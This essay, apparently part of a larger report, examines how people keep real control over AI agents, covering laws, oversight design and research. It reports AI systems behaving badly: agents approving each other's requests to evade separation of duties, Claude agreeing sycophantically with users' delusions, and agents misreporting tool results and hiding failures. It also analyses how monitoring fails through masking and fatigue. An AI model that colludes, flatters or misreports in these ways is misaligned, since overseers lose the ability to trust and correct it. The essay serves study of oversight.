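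AI agents can also influence each other in ways that human approvers normally can't. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* quotes an industry analysis which says that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other." Suppose the trip agent needs the finance agent's approval but can also give it instructions. The trip agent could include the approval in a task it assigns, and the firm would have two signatures for a decision that only one agent made. A second AI approver is more useful if the requesting agent can't instruct it and it gets its own evidence, such as refund terms taken directly from the airline. If a decision could cause a loss the firm couldn't recover from, at least one approver should be a person.

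### Public rules at the end of 2026

Governments have written few rules for AI booking agents, but several laws and proposals keep decisions for people in hiring, policing, war and the release of new models. They differ in which decisions people must make and in whether anyone has to show that people really make them.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Decision it keeps for people | Limits on means | Evidence that people use the decision |
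|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 14** | Law, but doesn't apply until December 2027 | Whether to use, overrule or stop a high-risk system | The system must be able to stop safely | Little, except for biometric identification |
| **Singapore's agentic AI framework** | Voluntary | Approval at important checkpoints | Limited tools and access | Recommends audits of human oversight |
| **US directive on autonomous weapons** | Department policy, with an update ordered | Judgement over the use of force | Limits on time, area and design | Reviews of the weapon, not of each decision |
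| **US frontier AI bills** | Proposals | Whether a developer may release a model | Strongest in the SAFE AI Act | Tests of models; SAFE could require human oversight |
| **US-China understanding** | Reported, with no published text | Some part in military decisions | None reported | None reported |

### Article 14 and the right to say no

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. An AI travel agent wouldn't normally be one. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it and interpret its results. They must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular case, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to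 a safe stop.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in June the EU postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed on 29 July that the change was in force. The Commission's consolidated text shows no amendment to Article 14.

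Article 14 gives people the power to refuse a system's decisions and to stop it, but in most cases it doesn't require the system to wait for a person's decision before acting. For example, a company could let software reject thousands of job applications, with a trained employee able to overrule any of them. Article 14 limits how the system acts only indirectly, by requiring that people can understand and interrupt it. The safe stop is valuable and resembles Carey and Everitt's condition of caution.

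The Act requires less evidence of human oversight than one might expect. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires the logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. An employer could therefore keep complete logs of its software's decisions without recording whether anyone considered overruling them.

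A court might still find that someone who approves everything unread isn't overseeing the system "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that setting a clear standard for effective oversight remains difficult. Article 14 also calls for overseers to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on machines, but being aware of this doesn't show that they catch errors.

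The rules for biometric identification are much stricter. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the right competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Both must be "natural persons", so an AI can't be one of them. The Act therefore keeps the decision to act for people, and it requires a record of who made it. However, a large exception lets EU or national law waive the two-person rule for police, migration, border control and asylum if the rule is considered disproportionate. False matches in these areas can do some of the worst harm.

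The law limits both decisions when police search recorded material for a suspect's face. Police need permission from a judge, or from an authority whose decisions a court can review, unless they are making a first identification from objective facts linked to the crime. They may not search without a link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and they may not make a decision that harms someone legally based only on the match. They must document each use. However, they can search first and request permission up to 48 hours later. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the data, but they will already have seen the result.

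### Singapore's advice on checkpoints

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority addresses AI agents more directly in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can access, and to identify which actions a person must approve, such as payments and permanent deletions. It therefore covers both whether an agent acts and how it acts.

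The framework also recommends training the people who give approval and regularly auditing whether their oversight works. This comes closer than Article 14 does to checking whether anyone uses the power to refuse. An audit could find, for example, that a manager had approved 400 payments after spending two seconds on each. But the framework is voluntary, so firms can skip the audit.

### Judgement over the use of force

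The US Defense Department issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and reissued it as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The policy requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive sets requirements but prohibits no particular weapon.

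The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the directive defines weapons mainly by the operator's role in choosing targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous one can, once activated, select and attack targets by itself, so the commander decides whether to send it but not whom or what it hits. The choice of target could technically be called "execution", but it is the decision that matters most to the people in the area.

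The directive limits what the weapon can decide. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or ask an operator. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, adds that those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. So the policy restricts both whether and how the weapon acts, but how much human judgement is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation.

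Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, though the deputy secretary can waive most of these reviews for urgent military need. The reviews provide evidence about the weapon and its operators' training, but they can't show that a commander thought about a particular strike.

The policy may also be changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. On 24 July, Just Security still described the update as pending. The deadline was 3 September, so the 2023 wording is worth checking against the latest version.

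According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would put the requirement for human judgement into law. This would make the requirement harder to revise. The bill would also require systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". But responsibility is a weaker safeguard than judgement, because a commander can be responsible for an attack they had no realistic chance to prevent.

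### Approval before a model's release

Three bills in the US Congress, none of which is law, address whether a developer may release a powerful model at all. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The government would therefore decide whether the model is released, while the developer would still make most of the decisions about how to build it. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to test models, so the quality of the regulator's decision would depend on the quality of those tests.

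Approving a model's release covers a whole class of later uses. A regulator that approves a model in March won't see the booking agent that someone builds with it in May. Approval at release can also come late, because a company may already be using the model internally to write code or do research.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, addresses that gap. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external use. The regulator could limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require the company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. The bill would therefore restrict how companies develop models as well as whether they release them. It is the only one of the three that they describe as letting the regulator require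 human oversight inside a company. What counts as meaningful oversight, and how a company would prove it, would depend on the regulator's requirements.

The government's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately under the SAFE AI Act, but most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government would have little of the inside information it needs to know when to stop a company.

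### An understanding without a text

After the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, which reported his remark in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that, by China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

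"Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target, or that an officer approved the software last year. Both governments had been much clearer in November 2024, when they announced that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a single, identifiable decision. Military decisions made with AI include thousands of smaller ones, from routing supplies to ranking targets, and neither government has published a list of those it would keep for people. Even with a list, checking would be difficult, because an observer who sees a missile launched can't tell whether an officer weighed the strike for an hour or approved it in a few seconds as one of fifty.

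## What else must people keep for the decision to remain theirs?

The most serious objection to keeping only the decision whether an AI acts is that whoever controls the means can come to control the decision too. An officer who weighs a strike for an hour may still rely on software that found the target, ranked it above others and estimated who was nearby.

Suppose the office manager has used the same booking agent for three years. She can still call off any trip or stop using the agent. But the agent tells her which flights exist and picks the three she sees. The clerk who used to book travel has left, so nobody at the firm can easily take over the work, and stopping would be expensive because the firm gets its discounted fares only through the agent's account. Any of these four problems could make her decision a formality.

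### Facts and options that come from the AI

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how an AI's information and advice affect people's own judgement. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The study counts a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

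One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as those about purely technical work. A stronger one rated how likely the rest were to cause each kind of harm and checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs** | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
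| **Value judgements** | A user trusts only Claude to say what is right | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| **Actions** | A user hands over decisions in many parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

When Claude distorted a user's beliefs, it tended to agree too readily with what the user already thought, or to give precise answers about things it couldn't know, such as another person's feelings. It seldom invented facts. A booking agent could mislead a manager in the same way. If she writes that the client will surely keep the meeting and the agent agrees, she is more likely to approve a non-refundable fare, although the agent has told her nothing new.

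Claude also framed people's options by writing complete messages to partners and relatives, sometimes with instructions about when to send them. Some users sent these messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They had kept their formal authority, since they were free to change the message or not send it.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. User ratings therefore wouldn't reveal the problem, and training a model on them could make it worse.

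These findings apply only loosely to agents at work. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, and booking a business trip is probably closer to software development. The grading was also rough. The model came within one level of human raters in over 95% of test cases, but on a scale of only four levels. However, Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because a single conversation can't show how someone's judgement changes over three years, and people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

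*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents carrying out tasks misrepresented what their tools had returned, gave reasons that hadn't driven their actions, and wrote reports that concealed failures. People are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

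The manager can reduce her dependence on the agent's facts by getting the important ones from other sources, such as the airline's refund terms. Before she looks at any flights, she could write down what the trip is worth and how likely the client is to cancel, to guard against anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important points and to design screens that let an overseer quickly catch up on what the agent is doing.

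People need some skill at the task to make use of better facts. Dissanayake and colleagues watched people check an agent's programs. Some of them ran checks too general to reveal the hidden fault, and others saw evidence of the fault but misread it.

### Skills and staff that disappear

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues likewise think that overseeing an AI agent gradually weakens the abilities that oversight needs, because the overseer spends less time looking for evidence and working through problems.

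The evidence for this comes mostly from older kinds of automation and from chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues cite an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence that an experienced manager would forget how to judge a fare. Their concern about beginners is more convincing, because someone who has never booked a trip without an agent may never learn what a reasonable fare is.

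Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who can no longer navigate by the stars are no worse off if they have satellite navigation. A person does need the skills to perceive her situation accurately and act on her own values. The manager can safely forget how an airline's website works, but she needs to remember that a cheap fare may be expensive to cancel.

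Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* makes preserving such capacities a condition of legitimate delegation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations train overseers to notice their own fatigue, rotate them, and give them work that maintains their skills. For instance, the manager could book one trip in ten herself. These measures take time now but help only when something goes wrong, so a busy firm will be tempted to skip them.

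Firms may even let skills decline before an AI can do the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that employers and workers have less reason to invest in learning a task once they expect it to be automated. If the firm leaves its travel clerk's job unfilled because it expects the agent to improve, it will depend on the agent whether or not the agent improves.

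### Stopping that costs too much

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with whole societies. They argue that people could lose control of economies, cultures and states without any AI trying to seize power. People influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the systems depend on their work. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes and its soldiers' obedience has good reason to keep both reasonably content. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue.

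People might keep every formal right in such a society. Politicians would still pass laws, but AI systems would advise them, draft the laws and explain existing law. An oversight board reviewing an AI's decision might need another AI to understand the decision.

Competition would make this hard to reverse. Suppose checking every booking adds 4% to a travel company's costs, and its profit margin is 3%. If customers won't pay more, the company can't keep checking unless its rivals do too. Even if all its directors want human oversight and have the authority to require it, the company may be unable to afford it.

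The argument has several critics. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* holds that the most convincing versions either need misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue what people want, or end with a few people holding power. Even if nobody earned wages, owners of companies and land would still receive income from them. The essay adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help.

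Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence shrinking may organise, vote differently or refuse to use the technology. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could alone cause social upheaval before the technology arrives, so a smooth decline in human influence is unlikely.

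A reply to critics, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, accepts that states can regulate economies and culture can influence states. But it argues that people who expect one system to rescue another miss that AI reduces the need for people in all of them at once.

The critics are right that Kulveit and colleagues haven't shown that everyone would lose control. Their paper makes an argument about incentives and doesn't measure how far the process has gone. But if a small group of owners and officials kept control, most people would still have lost it. And waiting to respond works only if people can still change course later, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

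Their remedies include laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on revenue from AI. They regard these limits as stopgaps. They acknowledge that the more the limits cost, the harder firms will try to avoid them, and that countries would have to act together.

A single firm has easier options. It could hold its discounted fares in its own name, keep an account with a second booking service, and turn the agent off for a week each year to see whether the staff can cope. As with the school budgets, the firm's right to refuse the agent is worth more if it can manage tolerably without it.

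### What makes human control meaningful?

The problems so far suggest that a person's control depends on more than her right to say no. Philosophers have tried to describe what else it needs under the name "meaningful human control", a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report, and within a year it was central to discussions at the United Nations. The term still has no universally accepted definition.

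The best-known account, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking, the test mentioned at the start, requires that the system would behave differently if the relevant people's reasons were different. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it. If the only employee who understood the booking agent has left, tracing may fail even though every booking is good.

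Baum and colleagues explain that tracking depends on which reasons one considers. Proximal reasons are close to a particular action, such as the intention to brake now or to book this flight. Distal reasons are broader and further from the action, such as plans, values and the duties of a job. A self-driving car might brake, merge and give way perfectly without following its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. It would track her proximal reasons but not her distal ones.

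The trip agent could fail in the same way. The manager asks for a flight that lands before 9 p.m. and the agent finds one, so it tracks that reason. But she also wants to be able to cancel, and the firm expects her to protect its employees' personal data. An agent that buys a non-refundable ticket from an unknown site tracks neither of these reasons. Approving each step may not solve this, because she too may be thinking only about the landing time.

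Baum and colleagues follow another philosopher, Herman Veluwenkamp, who argues that the system must track the reasons that really count, whether or not they move the person. If it only had to track what the manager currently wants, an agent could satisfy the condition by changing what she wants, for example by persuading her to stop caring about refunds. In their account, many of the reasons that count come from her role, such as the firm's duty to protect passport numbers, which still applies if an agent has made her forget it.

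### Setting the terms beforehand

Baum and colleagues propose moving most supervision to before and after the work, which they call anticipatory oversight. They also intend it to let distal reasons shape what an agent does. The principal writes those reasons down in advance and revises them after inspecting the results.

Their main example is the research leader's messaging agent, which also schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests. Her instructions, which Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, contain four kinds of entry. They might look like this:

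| Part of the agenda | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| **Purposes** | Keep correspondence moving and protect time for research |
| **Limits on authority** | Decline routine invitations, but never send unpublished work outside the group |
| **Considerations** | Supervising students is a central part of the job; collaborators must be able to trust the group |
| **When to ask** | A student needs urgent help on the day a funder's report is due |

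Suppose her first version doesn't mention students. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a taken slot or a topic that seems minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to them. She would never have chosen this, and she couldn't have seen it from any single refusal. When she looks at the whole week, she notices the pattern, realises she had taken mentoring for granted, and adds it to the agenda.

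This works well for meetings, because she can apologise and see the students the following week. It works less well for the second problem Baum and colleagues describe, in which the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, with a plausible reason each time. By the time she inspects the pattern, others already have the manuscript. For harm that nobody can undo, she has to think of a firm limit beforehand and include it in the first version.

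Baum and colleagues want the agenda to contain reasons as well as rules. A rule to decline requests from journalists gives the wrong answer when the journalist is an old collaborator, while an agent given the reason for the rule might recognise the exception. But reasons give the agent more to interpret. In research they cite, language models did well on clearly presented ethical problems but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details in noisy situations, and a busy inbox is much more like the latter.

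They distinguish four ways in which the arrangement can fail:

| Failure | What happens to the students | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification** | The research leader never writes that supervision matters | The research leader |
| **Translation** | She writes it, but the system doesn't turn it into a form the agent can use | The provider |
| **Compliance** | The agent has a usable instruction and declines the meetings anyway | The provider |
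| **Inspection** | Nobody compares the week's refusals with the agenda | The research leader, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

Separating these failures is useful because their remedies differ. Rewriting the agenda would fix the first but wouldn't help with the third. Baum and colleagues also think the research leader owes the students an explanation even if she did everything one could reasonably expect. She isn't necessarily to blame, but she chose to delegate and had the chance to take precautions.

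### Does the paperwork only look like control?

An agenda, a log and a schedule of reviews can make people seem to be in control when nobody is. Baum and colleagues concede that their approach doesn't prevent this illusion, but argue that it makes the illusion easier to spot. A real agenda contains reasons that someone can question, whereas a document written to satisfy an auditor may contain only rules. A real inspection involves looking for patterns across many actions. The principal still has to answer for the result, even if she completed every form.

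The reply is fair but limited, because someone has to check before the illusion can be noticed, and a principal who skips her inspections is unlikely to investigate herself. The students have a reason to check, but Baum and colleagues acknowledge that students would need recognised standing to complain and the means to do so. The definition of tracking suggests a more direct test. The research leader could change one entry in a test copy, for instance by ranking students above journalists, and see whether the agent declines different meetings. If it still declines the same ones, the agenda isn't controlling the agent.

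Baum and colleagues describe what good oversight requires but don't report a trial of it. They warn that such oversight will fail in practice if the principal gets no help with the work it involves. If a high-risk system can't meet their requirements, they think people should wait to deploy it. That rule is sensible for a research leader, but a company whose rivals won't wait will find it harder to follow.

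### When correction hides a worse agent

Oversight itself can also make inspection fail. If somebody corrects an agent's mistakes and the firm then judges the agent by the corrected results, the agent looks better than it is. Azevedo (2026) calls this masking in *Minimal Oversight*.

In Azevedo's model, if an agent gets a share *s* of its work right and a reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors, the share that is right in the end is

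*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*.

If an agent is right two thirds of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, 90% of the final results are right. Judged by those results, the agent appears 35% more competent than it is.

Suppose an assistant checks the messaging agent's replies before they go out, and the service switches to a worse model:

| | Right before checking | Errors the assistant catches | Replies corrected | Right when sent |
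|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 90% | 18% | 98% |
| New model | 60% | 90% | 36% | 96% |
| New model, tired assistant | 60% | 45% | 18% | 78% |

The new model makes twice as many errors, but a research leader who looks only at the replies that go out sees accuracy fall from 98% to 96%. She might reasonably conclude that the agent no longer needs checking. If she then lets it send its own replies, 40% of them will be wrong.

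Here, as Azevedo points out, the corrector's work hides information from the principal, whereas in the usual economic models the delegate hides it. An automated reviewer could have the same effect by blocking an agent's harmful actions so reliably that the user never learns how often the agent attempts them.

Azevedo's remedy is to record results both before and after correction, and to base the agent's authority on the results before correction. The research leader could notice a problem even from the correction rate alone, since it doubles from 18% to 36%. But she could miss the problem in the last row of the table, where a tired assistant corrects no more of the new model's replies than an alert one corrected of the old model's. The correction rate then looks normal while a fifth of the replies that go out are wrong. Someone other than the assistant has to check a random sample of replies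 to notice this.

In the model, the share of work a reviewer has to check also grows quickly as the agent gets worse. If the firm wants 80% of the output to be right and the reviewer catches 65% of errors, she has to check at least 31% of the work when the agent is right 75% of the time, and at least 85% when it is right only 55% of the time.

Azevedo tested these ideas on simulations and one partly reconstructed software project, so the results don't show how common masking is in companies. In the simulations, a policy based on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority. The simulations assume that reviewers always catch the same share of errors, which the experiments on approval fatigue make doubtful. But the basic point follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on the simulations.

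### Is a right to stop enough?

There are three plausible positions on what people have to keep.

One view is that the right to start and stop an AI is enough. People already depend on surgeons and pilots whose work they couldn't do or fully understand. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't defend a right to stop as such, but much of its reasoning supports this view. It argues that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because the AI would be more competent than they are and could tell them truthfully when something was going wrong. Insisting on human decisions could then be a serious mistake.

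This position is persuasive if the AI is truthful and serves the person's interests. But such an AI already refrains from misleading her, flattering her or making itself indispensable. The position therefore depends on limits to the AI's methods, and on training to supply them. A person who can't verify that the training worked has little protection if it didn't.

A second position is that people need both a right to stop the AI and limits on the means it uses. Carey and Everitt's conditions for shutdown are one version. In Mateescu's version, delegation is legitimate only if people authorise it, set clear limits on its scope and keep the practical capacities they need to supervise, and if they can revoke it, follow what the agent did and why, and contest the results. Under these conditions, the manager can let the agent choose flights and hotels, but she cannot give it control of the evidence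 or of her ability to manage without it.

This position has a remedy for each of the four problems, but they take time and money, and nobody has tested them together. Some are also much easier to apply than others. Software can block a payment, but it can't make a manager practise booking trips or think about a fare before she sees the agent's suggestion.

The third position is that oversight can't survive once people have given up the means. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to this view. They describe citizens who still vote and hold formal power, though important decisions no longer depend on them. They propose ways to strengthen human influence, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping its decline. Mitchell and colleagues share some of their pessimism about present systems, but believe better design and working practices could keep overseers capable.

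| Position | Where it is most convincing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **A right to stop is enough** | The AI is truthful and well aligned, and stopping is cheap | People often can't verify the first condition, and the second may change |
| **A right to stop plus limits on means** | One organisation can set the limits and check them | The limits cost money, and people have to keep up their skills |
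| **Oversight can't survive the loss of the means** | Many firms or states compete, and AI does most of the work | It underrates people's ability to resist and to set common rules |

For a single firm, the second position fits the evidence best. The four problems are real, but a manager can get facts from an airline, and her employer can keep a second supplier. The third position becomes stronger as the scale grows. A manager can stop her agent and a firm can stop all of its agents, but nobody has a right to stop an economy. A firm that accepts limits when others don't may also lose business to them.

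People could find out how far competition has already weakened such limits. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. If both rose quickly in the most competitive industries, while firms that kept human checks lost customers, that would support the third position. If firms with and without such checks did equally well, that would support the second.
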